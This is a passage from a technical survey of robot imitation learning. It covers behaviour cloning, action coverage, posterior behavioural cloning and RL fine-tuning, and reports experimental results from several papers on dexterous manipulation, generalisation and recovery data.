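A policy that starts from demonstrations can still find new strategies. In simulated tests by Arunachalam and colleagues, operators rotated a cube by leaving it on the palm and pushing it with the thumb and last finger. After being cloned from these demonstrations and trained with RL, the policy instead picked up the cube and turned it between two fingers. Neither cloning alone nor RL from a random start succeeded at this task. But the reward increased as the cube approached its target, which gave the robot feedback on new movements before they fully succeeded. The experiment therefore does not show that a sparse reward would have led to the same strategy.

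The ceiling can also appear as slow or clumsy movement. In these simulated tests, the operators started and stopped abruptly, while the policies trained with RL moved much more smoothly. A perfect clone of the operators would have kept the pauses, but a test that measures only whether the cube has turned far enough would not penalise them.

### Skills that people cannot easily demonstrate

Behaviour cloning requires demonstrations, so it cannot teach a skill that nobody can make the robot perform. Rajeswaran and colleagues found it hard to collect good demonstrations of the pen task because their operators could not feel the pen. They instead trained a policy with RL on a carefully shaped reward and recorded its behaviour as demonstrations.

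The 3.33 hours that DAPG needed on the pen task do not include training the expert policy that produced the demonstrations. RL with a shaped reward took 96 hours to reach 90 per cent success. Later papers tend to overlook the source of the pen recordings. Fu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both list them as human demonstrations.

Better equipment can make teleoperation easier. Mosbach and colleagues gave six newcomers a glove that resists the fingers when the simulated hand touches something. On average, they opened a door in 6.5 seconds with this feedback and 9.4 seconds without it. But slow, careful control is still very different from quick finger movement. Operators in the study by Arunachalam and colleagues took about 150 seconds to demonstrate rotating a cube on the robot's palm.

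Spinning a pen is harder still, because the fingers have to release it and catch it again at the right moment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"*, concluded that teleoperation was unsuitable. Signals take too long to travel between the operator and the robot, and the translation from human to robot fingers is too inaccurate. They used RL to create the demonstrations:

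1. In simulation, they trained an expert policy that knew the pen's exact position, shape and physical properties. A shaped reward paid for rotation and penalised tilting.
2. They cloned the expert's simulated behaviour into a policy that senses only the joints of the robot's hand.
3. They replayed the expert's recorded commands on a physical Allegro hand, without any feedback, and kept 45 attempts in which the object made at least one full turn.
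4. They fine-tuned the cloned policy on those 45 attempts.

The researchers still designed six starting grasps themselves, based on how humans spin pens. When training started from only one of these, the policy never learned to make the fingers let go and take hold again.

Averaged over ten objects, the final policy achieved at least half a turn in about 65 per cent of trials, compared with about 47 per cent for simple replay. It did better than replay on every object, including seven that had not appeared in the real recordings. It probably helped that the researchers had discarded the failed replays and that the policy could react to the hand's joint positions, whereas a replay continues regardless of what happens. Cloning worked well in the last steps only because RL had already found a way to spin the pen.

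The most capable pen-spinning system so far relies even more on practice. In *RoboPSer*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation for ten kinds of spin and tested them on two types of robot hand. Without further training, every policy failed in all 50 trials. Small errors in force or timing could jam the fingers or make the hand drop the pen. After three stages of improvement, the policies succeeded in 98 per cent of trials on average, and in at least 90 per cent on every task.

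The system could learn little from failed attempts alone, because the hand often dropped the pen before the later parts of the movement. In the first stage, people therefore studied recordings of the failures and indicated how the pen should have been positioned. A program identified which joints might produce that change, and trials on the physical hand determined the exact size and timing of the corrections. The successful attempts were then used to improve the simulator, where the policies were trained further. In the last stage, RL on the physical hand produced short sequences of corrections, which were added to the policy's commands.

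So human knowledge mattered even though nobody demonstrated the finger movements. A person can often see that a finger is in the way even if they can't supply the right force at the right moment. But human technique was not always a good guide. For one family of spins, policies based on the fast human style failed within a third of a turn even in simulation, so the researchers switched to slower versions.

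In another task, practice on the physical hand produced a movement the researchers had not planned. The pen spun about half a turn on the middle finger's nail before dropping into the next gap between the fingers.

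## Why a clone can omit actions its demonstrator would take

A perfect clone of the box demonstrators copies their occasional side grips, but a clone trained on only a few recordings can omit them. If each demonstration has a 10 per cent chance of including a side grip, the probability that ten demonstrations include none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. In that case, the best-fitting clone never grips from the side.

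Omitting the side grip lowers the clone's success rate only from 51 per cent to 50, but it matters much more for RL fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can raise the success rate to 60 per cent if the robot sometimes grips from the side, because it can learn from its own attempts that this works better. A clone that only grips from the top collects no evidence about other grips and stays at 50 per cent.

Longer tasks make omissions more likely. If a task involves 20 separate choices like this one, only about one in 5,000 sets of ten demonstrations will show both grips at every choice. If only one recording passes through a state, a clone that fits that recording exactly learns only one action there.

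### Measuring action coverage

In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker and colleagues give a measure of how much of the demonstrator's behaviour a policy retains. A policy π has *action coverage* κ if, in every state and for every action,

π(a|s) ≥ κ · p(a|s)

where p(a|s) is the demonstrator's probability. (They write γ for this factor, the letter that usually stands for the discount factor.) Coverage is 1 only if the policy matches the demonstrator exactly, and it is 0 if the policy omits any action that the demonstrator might take. If two of the ten demonstrations had shown a side grip, the clone's probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.2, and its coverage would be 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

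A policy with coverage κ may need up to 1/κ times as many attempts as the demonstrator to produce a demonstrated action. If κ is 0.1, the probability of the side grip could be as low as 0.01, and the robot would need 100 attempts on average to produce one, compared with 10 for the demonstrator. The definition sets no minimum probability for the push, because the demonstrators never push.

### When practice cannot reveal the missing action

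Wagenmaker and colleagues use an even simpler task to prove that fine-tuning can fail however long it runs. The task has three actions and two versions. The first action fails in both versions. In one version only the second action succeeds, and in the other only the third. Suppose the demonstrator takes the first action 96 per cent of the time and each of the others 2 per cent. The probability that five demonstrations contain only the first action is then 0.96⁵, or about 82 per cent.

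A clone of those five demonstrations always takes the first action and always fails. Its attempts look identical in the two versions, so no number of them can reveal which of the other actions works. Any learning algorithm that relies on these attempts will succeed at most 50 per cent of the time in at least one version, although each version has a policy that always succeeds.

The result depends on combining an incomplete clone with a fine-tuning method that only runs the clone. A method that instead tried each action once would solve the task in three attempts. The demonstrator's low success rate of 2 per cent also helps the proof, because the actions worth learning are the ones most easily left out of the recordings.

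### What uniform noise costs

The obvious remedy is to make the clone choose at random now and then. With A possible actions and a probability α of a random choice, the policy becomes

π(a|s) = (1 − α) · π_clone(a|s) + α/A

If the clone picks a random action with probability α at each step, it can take every available action, but it also acts at random in states where the demonstrations left no doubt about what to do. Suppose a task has 100 steps with two possible actions at each, and one wrong action makes the episode fail. A random choice is wrong half the time, so a clone that is otherwise perfect succeeds with probability (1 − α/2)¹⁰⁰. To keep its success rate at 95% or higher, α can be at most about 0.001.

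Suppose too that some episodes start in a different state, where the demonstrator takes two actions equally often but the recordings happen to show only one. The noisy clone takes the missing action with probability 0.0005. On average, the clone needs 2,000 visits to that state to take the missing action once, whereas the demonstrator would need two.

Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable in some tasks. Their construction combines a sequence in which every step must be correct with increasingly rare starting states, one of which appears about once in the dataset. If the noisy clone's return may fall at most ε below the demonstrator's, its guaranteed coverage is at most 64ε/A. An ordinary clone improves with more demonstrations, so the noise must shrink as the dataset grows to preserve the clone's performance. The noisy clone then takes longer to try an action that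 the demonstrations omit in a rare state.

### Adding randomness where recordings are few

Posterior behavioural cloning varies the randomness from state to state. It treats the demonstrator's action probabilities as unknown and initially regards all possible values as equally plausible. The recordings then make some values more plausible than others, and the policy averages over what remains. With a finite list of actions, the average has a simple form:

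posterior probability = (count + 1) / (total + A)

Here "count" is the number of recordings of a state in which the action appears, and "total" is the number of recordings of that state. If all ten recordings of a state show the top grip, the top grip gets a probability of 11/13, and the side grip and push get 1/13 each. In a state with two possible actions, an action that never appears gets 1/3 after one recording and 1/1,002 after a thousand.

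The method then mixes this posterior policy with the ordinary clone, giving the posterior policy a weight of 1/max(A, H, log(HT)), where H is the horizon and T is the number of demonstrations. In the box example that weight is one third, and the final probabilities are 37/39, 1/39 and 1/39. The robot grips from the side about once in 39 attempts, which is often enough for RL to learn the grip's advantage. Before any RL, the robot's success rate is about 51.5 per cent, slightly above the ordinary clone's 50.

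The push also gets 1/39, because the formula does not distinguish actions that demonstrators take rarely from actions they never take. RL could therefore discover the push as well, but this depends on having only three actions to list, and nobody can list all the movements of a 24-joint hand. Even with three actions, 1,000 recordings without a push would lower its posterior probability to 1/1,003 before mixing.

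For tasks with finite numbers of states and actions, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture's shortfall relative to the demonstrator shrinks at the same rate as an ordinary clone's, which Rajaraman and colleagues showed is the best possible rate. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the mixture's coverage is about 1/(A + H) for actions that the demonstrator takes with probability up to about 1/A, where A is the number of actions and H is the horizon. Unlike coverage from uniform noise, this does not fall as demonstrations accumulate. The extra randomness reduces performance only slightly because it is concentrated in states where the ordinary clone might well have been wrong anyway. Wagenmaker and colleagues also show that no method that keeps the clone's rate can guarantee coverage much above 1/A, so the mixture is close to the best possible when H is no larger than A.

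### Estimating uncertainty with an ensemble

Joint positions are continuous, so there is nothing to count. A simple case shows what can replace the counts. Suppose the demonstrator's actions in one state scatter around an unknown average with a known standard deviation σ, and the average is initially uncertain with variance 1. After n recordings, the remaining variance of the average is

σ² / (σ² + n)

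With σ = 1, this variance is 0.5 after one recording and about 0.01 after a hundred. The posterior policy adds noise with this variance to the clone's ordinary variation.

Real states differ from one another, so Wagenmaker and colleagues estimate the uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on slightly different data:

1. They make several versions of the dataset by drawing recordings at random with replacement, so each version repeats some recordings and omits others.
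2. They train a simple network on each version to predict the demonstrator's action.
3. In each recorded state, they measure how much the networks' predictions differ.
4. They train the final diffusion policy with the usual cloning loss, but add random noise to the recorded actions in proportion to that disagreement.

None of these steps uses a reward. The ensembles contained 5 to 100 networks. Adding too much noise lowered success rates both before and after RL.

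### How much wider clones gain from practice

The largest test used 16 simulated kitchen tasks from LIBERO, with 25 demonstrations of each and one policy for all of them. The robot practised each task, and a critic learned from the successes and failures. In the final test, the robot sampled 32 actions at each decision and executed the one the critic rated highest, a method called best-of-N selection. A third policy, trained with equally strong noise in every state, served as a further comparison. Average success rates were:

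| Policy | Before practice | After 1,000 attempts per task | After 2,000 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clone | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Clone with uniform noise | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The policies had almost the same initial success rates, so those rates did not predict how much each policy would improve. Posterior cloning finally beat the ordinary clone by 27 points, and uniform noise provided 11 of those points. That is better than the worst-case theory might suggest, although the researchers had tuned the noise level for the best result.

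Posterior cloning's advantage over ordinary cloning was usually smaller with more demonstrations. On robomimic's Square task, with 300 demonstrations, the success rate after 2,000 practice attempts was 56.8 per cent with posterior cloning and 54.4 per cent with ordinary cloning. On the cube-lifting task, with only 20 demonstrations, the rates were 81.3 per cent with posterior cloning and 68.1 per cent with ordinary cloning. Another series of experiments on Square varied the number of demonstrations and fine-tuned by learning which starting noise z to feed into the frozen clone. With 50 demonstrations, the ordinary clone did as well as the posterior one. This fits the theory, because the members of an ensemble trained on plenty of data make similar predictions, so the ensemble adds little noise.

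On a physical arm, the researchers recorded ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then fine-tuned each policy over 100 practice attempts. The ordinary clone improved from 3 successes in 20 trials to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. On a second task, picking up a banana, the ordinary clone improved from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. The posterior clone was already ahead before practice, so fine-tuning accounts for only part of the final gap, and with 20 trials the size of each gain is uncertain.

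Wider action choices could help in two ways. They could produce more informative practice data, or they could give the critic better options to choose from afterwards. Wagenmaker and colleagues separated the two on the cube-lifting task by letting one policy practise and another supply the candidate actions in the final test:

| Policy that practised | Policy that supplied the candidates | Success rate |
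|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 68.1% |
| Ordinary | Posterior | 82.7% |
| Posterior | Ordinary | 29.4% |
| Posterior | Posterior | 81.3% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the wider choice of actions in the final test. Wider practice data brought no gain, and combining it with the ordinary clone's candidates greatly reduced performance, which the paper does not explain. In the three-action proof, the narrow clone fails because its attempts provide no information about the better actions. In this experiment, the ordinary clone's attempts trained the critic well enough to choose among the posterior clone's actions, but the ordinary clone did not offer good actions to select.

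### Support when no probability is exactly zero

The three-action proof applies only if an action has probability exactly zero. Gaussian policies give every action within the robot's range a positive probability density, and diffusion policies usually do. But a robot using one of these policies may still never take a useful action in the number of attempts it can make. If each attempt includes the action with probability p, the chance that 2,000 attempts all miss it is 14 per cent if p is 0.001 and 98 per cent if p is 0.00001. In the second case the action is outside the policy's *effective support*, although its probability is positive. With continuous actions, p is the probability of the whole range of movements that would work, since any exact joint position has probability zero.

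Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, build the number of attempts into their measure. They study language models, where x is a prompt and y is a complete response. Their *coverage profile* is

Cov_N = probability that p(y|x) / π(y|x) ≥ N, for responses y drawn from p

where p is the distribution behind the training data and π is the trained model. It is the share of the data distribution's responses that the model makes at least N times too rare, so lower is better. The box clone that learned only top grips has a coverage profile of 0.1 for every N, because the side grip makes up a tenth of the demonstrators' behaviour and the clone never produces it. Chen and colleagues prove that this quantity, measured against a policy that does the task well, determines how far best-of-N selection can fall short of that policy. A good coverage profile is therefore both necessary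 and sufficient for best-of-N selection to succeed.

They also find that training by log-probability tends to produce good coverage. With 95 per cent confidence, a particular response absent from n examples has a probability below about 3/n, or 3 per cent for 100 examples. Omitting a single response makes the KL divergence infinite but adds only that response's probability to the coverage profile. Their main theorem extends this to general models. The bound on the coverage profile falls as the data grow, improves for larger N and does not depend explicitly on response length.

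This is compatible with what Wagenmaker and colleagues proved, because Chen and colleagues ask how much of the demonstrator's probability the clone is missing, while Wagenmaker and colleagues ask whether it is missing any action entirely. A small missing share does little harm if the demonstrator usually succeeds, but it can do up to ten times as much harm if only one response in ten in the data is correct. In the three-action task, the clone lacks 4 per cent of the demonstrator's behaviour, including the entire 2 per cent that succeeds. Robot datasets that consist of successful demonstrations are usually far from this extreme, but they are often small, and flow and diffusion policies maximise log-probability only approximately.

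Nobody can calculate either measure for a real demonstrator, because the demonstrator's exact probabilities are unknown. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) instead uses *pass@k*, the share of starting scenes in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose one policy always succeeds in half the scenes and never in the others, while another succeeds half the time in every scene. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but the first has a pass@10 of 50 per cent and the second has a pass@10 of 99.9 per cent. The second policy gives RL successes to learn from in every scene.

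Sun and colleagues tested posterior cloning on five simulated tasks with 200 demonstrations each. It kept pass@10 higher than ordinary cloning did late in training, when an ordinary clone's coverage shrinks. On some tasks, however, it lowered pass@1, which it had not done in the original experiments. Sun and colleagues suspect that the added noise can spoil a demonstration by changing the action but not the scene, so the network may learn to close the gripper slightly to one side of the object. Their own method trains a generative model to produce scenes and matching actions together, then uses this model to supply half of the policy's training data. It achieved a higher pass@10 than posterior cloning, and its pass@1 matched or exceeded the ordinary clone's.

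Some of the narrowness comes from training a single network, not from gaps in the recordings. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, compared actions sampled from one clone with actions pooled from three clones trained on the same behaviour. The pooled actions were much more varied. A critic trained only on data from one narrow clone gets almost no alternative actions to compare in any state, so it cannot distinguish good actions from bad ones. Dong and colleagues therefore collected attempts from several clones and trained the critic on all of them at the start of RL. Averaged over their simulated manipulation tasks, fine-tuning performance was 26 per cent higher than when the critic was trained on the original recordings beforehand. More varied practice data helped here, unlike in the cube-lifting comparison, perhaps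 because RL kept collecting new attempts and updating the policy.

### Borrowing actions from similar situations

Posterior cloning widens the range of actions around those the demonstrator took in similar recorded states. This may not be enough if the task is new. *TMRL* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the policy's inputs instead of its actions. During training, it adds a random amount of noise to each input and gives the network the noise level. The input can be a list of positions, a 3D point cloud or the image features inside a VLA.

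A network trained without blur is an ordinary clone. With maximum blur, the input carries no information, so the network learns the overall mix of actions in the dataset. With intermediate blur, it produces actions from a range of similar situations. For example, if the demonstrators never pushed the box but did push a book across the same table, a blurred input could lead the robot to push the box.

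Hong and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian blur of standard deviation σ, the action distributions for two inputs c and c′ satisfy

TV ≤ (E‖w‖ / σ) · ‖c − c′‖

where TV is the total variation distance and w is a standard Gaussian vector of the same length as the input. For an input of 100 numbers, E‖w‖ is about 10. Two inputs that are 0.1 apart are then guaranteed to share at least half of their action probability once σ reaches 2. Nearby situations start to share actions at lower levels of blur than distant ones do.

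During fine-tuning, a small RL policy chooses the level of blur and the clone's starting noise z at each decision. The robot can use strong blur to find a new approach and weak blur for precise movements. Because the borrowed actions are whole demonstrated chunks, the arm moves coherently instead of trembling as it would with independent noise at each step.

In one simulated test, a robot had to move a cube from starting positions outside the training data. An ordinary clone and a posterior clone failed every attempt, while the policy with blurred inputs sometimes succeeded, and RL raised its success rate to nearly 100 per cent. Fine-tuning the posterior clone worked about as badly as fine-tuning the ordinary one. In another simulation, a robot hand that had learned to grasp three can-shaped objects had to pick up a marker. The hand's final success rate was 2.5 times as high as when RL controlled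 only the starting noise of an ordinary clone.

On physical arms, the method achieved nearly perfect success on three tasks after less than an hour of practice on each. Controlling only the starting noise achieved almost nothing. In one task, the VLA was supposed to put a sausage in a pot but nearly always reached for a carrot. The RL policy learned to blur the input strongly until the arm reached the sausage, and less after that, because the VLA could already put a held object in the pot. Hong and colleagues did not test posterior cloning on the physical robots. They warn that actions borrowed from another situation may be unsafe, and that the method still needs too much practice for many practical tasks.

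### Whether coverage is necessary or sufficient

The three-action task shows that a clone sometimes has to cover the demonstrator's actions, at least when a method only runs the clone. Other methods don't always need this coverage. Sun and Song note that a robot is still limited by a frozen clone's failures when a method controls only the clone's starting noise, but that a residual policy can overcome those failures as far as its corrections reach.

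No one has shown that coverage is sufficient for RL fine-tuning, and even fairly high coverage can be of little use in a long task. Suppose success requires the demonstrator's choice at ten separate points, and the clone gives each choice half the demonstrator's probability. Its coverage is 0.5, but it completes the sequence only 1/1,024 as often as the demonstrator. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open what would guarantee efficient fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues say the minimal conditions for RL are unknown even for language models. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, pass@k with a large k predicted RL results well among policies with similar pass@1. When pass@1 differed a lot, the better starting point depended on the task and the amount of practice.

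Coverage also describes only what the demonstrator does, so even a policy with a coverage of 1 for the box demonstrators would never push the box.

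## What imitation can reach without a task reward

Some cloned policies work in rooms where no demonstrations were recorded, outperform the people they learned from, or carry out instructions that never appear in their training data. These results are the best evidence that imitation can go beyond its data. They are all compatible with the total-variation ceiling, which limits how often a clone can succeed in ways its demonstrators never use, but they show how much a clone can achieve within that limit.

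### New positions, objects and rooms

A clone has to generalise even in the room where people recorded its demonstrations, because objects are never in exactly the same place twice. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured how this ability grows with data. A low-cost arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on the same sets of demonstrations and tested them on ten fixed layouts of the balls. ACT, which predicts chunks of 100 actions, and the diffusion policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 are pretrained VLAs. Their success rates were:

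| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3% | 28% | 45% | 93% | 88% |
| π0.5 | 40% | 70% | 68% | 75% | 73% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 10% | 53% | 35% | 38% |
| Diffusion policy | 0% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 40% |

With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper beside the ball. With 100, it reached the ball in 59 of 60 episodes. Pretraining gave π0.5 a large advantage when demonstrations were scarce, but no measurable one when they were plentiful. π0.5's performance changed little as demonstrations were added, but this may not reflect a real limit. Cowling trained for the same number of steps on every dataset, so the network saw each recording in the largest set about one-seventeenth as often as each one in the smallest. All ten layouts were within the area that the demonstrations covered, so the improvement from more data was in reliability at a familiar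 task.

Imitation can also reproduce unwanted behaviour from the demonstrations. In Cowling's recordings, the operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving. The diffusion policy predicts 1.6 seconds of actions at a time, so at the start of most demonstrations the correct prediction was to stay still. When Cowling trained it on the full recordings, the arm never started moving in 106 of 110 episodes. After Cowling cut out the opening pause, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150.

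Unfamiliar objects and rooms require more variety in the data. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) fits the gap between a policy's score and a perfect score with a power law:

gap = β · Xᵅ

Here X is the number of different objects or environments in the training data, and α is negative. If α were −0.5, four times as many objects would halve the gap on new objects. The gap showed no such clear relationship to the number of demonstrations when the objects and environments stayed the same. Another hundred demonstrations in the same kitchen may therefore help less in a new kitchen than a few from other kitchens.

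Large VLAs still perform worse as conditions become less familiar. *APT* (2026) tested π0.5 on a real robot with new objects, then added new containers, and finally a new environment. The model's performance fell significantly as these changes accumulated. Pretraining the action-generating part of the network differently gave better results in every setting.

Ai and colleagues report that the newer π0.7 model generalised to folding T-shirts on a type of robot for which they had no laundry-folding data, and that it did as well as expert operators on their first attempts with that robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports a success rate of 80 per cent. People had demonstrated folding on other robots, so the model was applying a known skill to an unfamiliar robot.

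The ceiling applies only to situations the demonstrators faced, so it doesn't directly limit results such as a robot opening drawers in a new kitchen. But people working in that kitchen would probably have opened the drawers in much the same way.

### Outvoting individual mistakes

A clone can also outperform its demonstrators in familiar situations if the demonstrators make different mistakes from one another. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this "transcendence" and define it as scoring higher than the best individual expert in the training data.

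An exact clone provably cannot outperform the best expert if every expert contributes equally in every situation. The clone copies the average of the experts' action probabilities, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, which is never higher than the best expert's. To do better, the clone has to favour its more probable actions, commonly by sampling at a low *temperature*, τ, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one.

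Suppose a robot can choose among five grasps, and each operator picks the right one 60 per cent of the time and each of the four wrong ones 10 per cent of the time. An ordinary clone also chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature τ to 0.5 raises this to 90 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as τ approaches zero, because the clone increasingly favours the operators' most common choice. In a task with ten such choices, the ordinary clone gets them all right in only 0.6 per cent of episodes, while a clone that always makes the most common choice gets them all right in every episode.

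This improvement reaches the ceiling. For a single choice, the operators pick the right grasp with probability 0.6, so a policy that always picks it is at a total variation distance of 0.4 from them, and 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The clone improves because it is designed to imitate its demonstrators less closely, but it still uses only grasps that they used.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess by training networks on online games between people rated below a set limit. At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably those where individual players tend to blunder.

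A third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. These players' moves varied less, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their mistakes were less random. A 1,000-rated player may play like a 1,500-rated player who makes occasional random errors, but adding such errors to a 2,000-rated player's moves does not produce 1,500-rated play. If all the players misunderstand a position in a similar way, the vote selects their mistaken move.

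A vote among the box demonstrators would choose the top grip, although the side grip works better, and the push would get no votes.

Voting may also do little for current robot policies, whose sampled actions often vary only slightly. When Pan and colleagues averaged 64 sampled actions on the wrench-hanging task, success did not improve.

A clone can sometimes beat every individual demonstrator without voting. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes "skill selection", which requires experts to produce more data on the subjects they know best. For example, one operator might succeed 90 per cent of the time with cups and 50 per cent with cloth, while another has the opposite strengths. Each would average 70 per cent on an equal mix of tasks. If nine-tenths of the cup recordings come from the cup specialist and nine-tenths of the cloth recordings from the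 cloth specialist, an exact clone succeeds 86 per cent of the time on both. It beats both operators' averages but does not exceed the ceiling, which is the success rate of the recordings.

Abreu and colleagues tested these effects with language models trained on statements by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew a fifth of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly. In other tests, no single expert could have given the answer because it required combining facts from two experts. A robot that joins part of one demonstration to part of another faces a similar problem.

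### New combinations of demonstrated skills

Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) found in *Same Scene, Different Task* that robots trained by ordinary cloning often fail to combine skills they have learned, such as picking up a blue cube and placing things on a green plate. Their simulated task had cubes and plates in four colours, making 16 combinations. They fine-tuned three VLAs on 50 demonstrations of each of the four same-colour pairs, then tested them on the other 12 combinations.

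When all their weights were fine-tuned, the VLAs succeeded in at least 98 per cent of trials on the demonstrated pairs and between 1 and 8 per cent on the new ones. Changing fewer of the pretrained weights sometimes helped, but the best ordinary fine-tuning run reached only 46 per cent on the new pairs. On a real arm, a clone succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with matching colours and 9 of 60 with new combinations. In one trial the robot picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one.

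If every recording shows a cube being placed on the matching plate, the cloning loss is the same for "use the plate named in the instruction" and "use the plate that matches the cube", because both rules lead to the same actions. Once the robot is holding the blue cube, the camera image is enough to predict the demonstrator's next movement, so the network can ignore the instruction. More recordings of matching pairs would not distinguish between the two rules.

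Yang and colleagues corrected much of this without new demonstrations or a reward. Their method separates the skill the robot needs from the details of the scene:

1. A vision-language model labels each part of every demonstration with the skill it shows, such as placing an object on the green plate.
2. The policy learns two internal summaries. One uses the instruction and images to represent the required skill, and the other uses only the images to represent the scene.
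3. The training program takes a recorded image and substitutes an instruction for a combination nobody demonstrated.
4. If this changes the skill needed at that moment, the program finds a recording of the new skill. It combines the skill summary from the altered instruction with the scene summary from that recording, and trains the network to predict the action recorded there.

If the new instruction changes only a later stage of the task, the program keeps the original action as the target. Training needed both kinds of altered instruction. For π0.5, success on new combinations was 84 per cent with both kinds and 15 per cent without the second. On the real arm, the method succeeded in 43 of 60 trials with new combinations. When the robot also had to press a coloured button, success on new combinations was lower, between 32 and 63 per cent. The method assumes that the stages always come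 in the same order and that the demonstrations include every individual skill.

*Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) reports a similar weakness in π0.5, which succeeded on 94 per cent of trials on its training tasks but averaged 39 per cent when the tests changed the target, the object or the scene. Five other VLAs averaged between 3 and 21 per cent on the changed tasks.

Much broader training data seems to help. Ai and colleagues say π0.7 shows "the first signs of compositional generalization", and their main example is putting a sweet potato into an air fryer. A person can guide the robot through the task one short instruction at a time, and the researchers can then use these instructions to train a separate high-level policy that gives them automatically. The robot learns a new sequence without teleoperation, but a person has worked out the sequence.

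### Demonstrated recoveries

People can also demonstrate how to recover when something goes wrong, but ordinary recordings contain few recoveries. Kshitiz and colleagues therefore used two people to collect data. An *operator* tried to complete the task while an *adversary* interfered, for instance by taking an item out of a box the operator had just packed. The operator had to carry on without starting again. In simulation, a program played the adversary.

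The researchers used these recordings for *midtraining*, an extra stage of cloning between general pretraining and training on a specific task. They labelled each part of an episode with what the operator had achieved in it and gave the policy a record of its last 120 actions, usually about two seconds of movement. The policy's input therefore changes after a failed grasp, even if the object has not moved.

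Kshitiz and colleagues compare datasets by counting the different transitions each contains, counting repeated transitions only once. In simulated packing, a box of crackers could be on the table or in one of three trays, so there were 12 possible moves between places. The ordinary demonstrations included three of these moves and the adversarial ones seven. Across all objects, with equal recording time, the ordinary demonstrations contained 54 different transitions and the adversarial ones 85. In real packing, the totals were 72 and 125, and most of the difference remained when the researchers counted only moves between places that appeared in both datasets.

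The count shows how well a dataset connects different situations, which matters for recovery. It does not directly measure the variety of movements, because two different ways of moving the crackers between the same trays count as one transition.

Midtraining on the adversarial recordings raised success on 20 simulated packing tasks from 54.7 to 69.7 per cent. On long tasks with unfamiliar goals or arrangements, success rose from 39.2 to 57.6 per cent. Without the record of past actions, success on those long tasks was 41.6 per cent, so the robot needed both the recoveries and some memory of its recent actions. With the smallest amount of training data, however, ordinary demonstrations gave 16.5 per cent success across all the unfamiliar tasks, compared with 6.0 per cent for the adversarial recordings.

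Physical robots improved too. Successes in 20 trials rose from 5 to 19 for taking apart interlocking LEGO bricks and from 3 to 14 for folding trousers. In one simulated comparison, the ordinary clone closed its gripper near a tuna can 23 times without ever lifting it. The other policy picked up the can with its left gripper, passed it to the right one and packed it.

Posterior behavioural cloning, which adds random variation where demonstrations are few, barely helped on the unfamiliar packing tasks. It reached 64.0 per cent, compared with 62.7 for ordinary cloning and 79.2 for midtraining on adversarial recordings. Recovering from a bad grasp usually takes a sequence of sensible movements, which small random variations are unlikely to produce.

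Trying a different grasp after a failure comes close to exploration within a single episode. But the network's weights do not change, so the next episode starts with the same policy. The alternative grasps also come from what operators did when the adversary forced them to adapt. The adversary raises the ceiling by making the operators more likely to recover, so a faithful clone also recovers more often.

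These recoveries also make later practice more productive. Kshitiz and colleagues let each policy practise the long unfamiliar tasks and retrained it on its successful attempts, a method called filtered cloning. They continued until it had 50 successes per task:

| Midtraining data | Average attempts per task | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 3,810 | 39.2% | 52.0% |
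| Adversarial demonstrations | 160 | 57.6% | 73.2% |

A policy that succeeded 39 per cent of the time on every task would need about 128 attempts to collect 50 successes. The average of 3,810 must therefore come mainly from one or more tasks on which the ordinary policy hardly ever succeeded. On a real packing task, the policy trained on adversarial data needed 28 attempts to collect 20 successes, and retraining raised its success rate from 60 to 85 per cent. The ordinary policy needed 82 attempts, and its success rate stayed at 20 per cent. Retraining seems to have reinforced some of its errors, such as packing an item the instruction did not name.

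Kshitiz and colleagues also tested whether a strong general-purpose model could manage without such training. They let GPT-6.2 Astra control two arms directly in the LEGO task. At each step it received camera images, the gripper positions and the current instruction, and chose a small movement for one arm. It succeeded in one of nine runs. The successful run took 88 minutes, 81 of them spent waiting for the model's responses.

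The model's plans were good, but it often failed at the fine movements needed to carry them out. It held the structure with one arm, pulled at a brick with the other and tried again after failures. But it often closed the gripper beside a brick, or twisted two bricks that it should have pulled straight apart. It had seen still images from human demonstrations but had no training on the task.

### Practising with a reward learned from demonstrations

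The robot can also practise without anyone designing a reward for the task. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations, and the robot then uses ordinary RL to maximise it. Many rewards can explain the same demonstrations. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, fits any behaviour because it makes every policy equally good.

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, derive the reward from a clone:

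reward(s, a) = α · [log π(a|s) − log p(a|s)]

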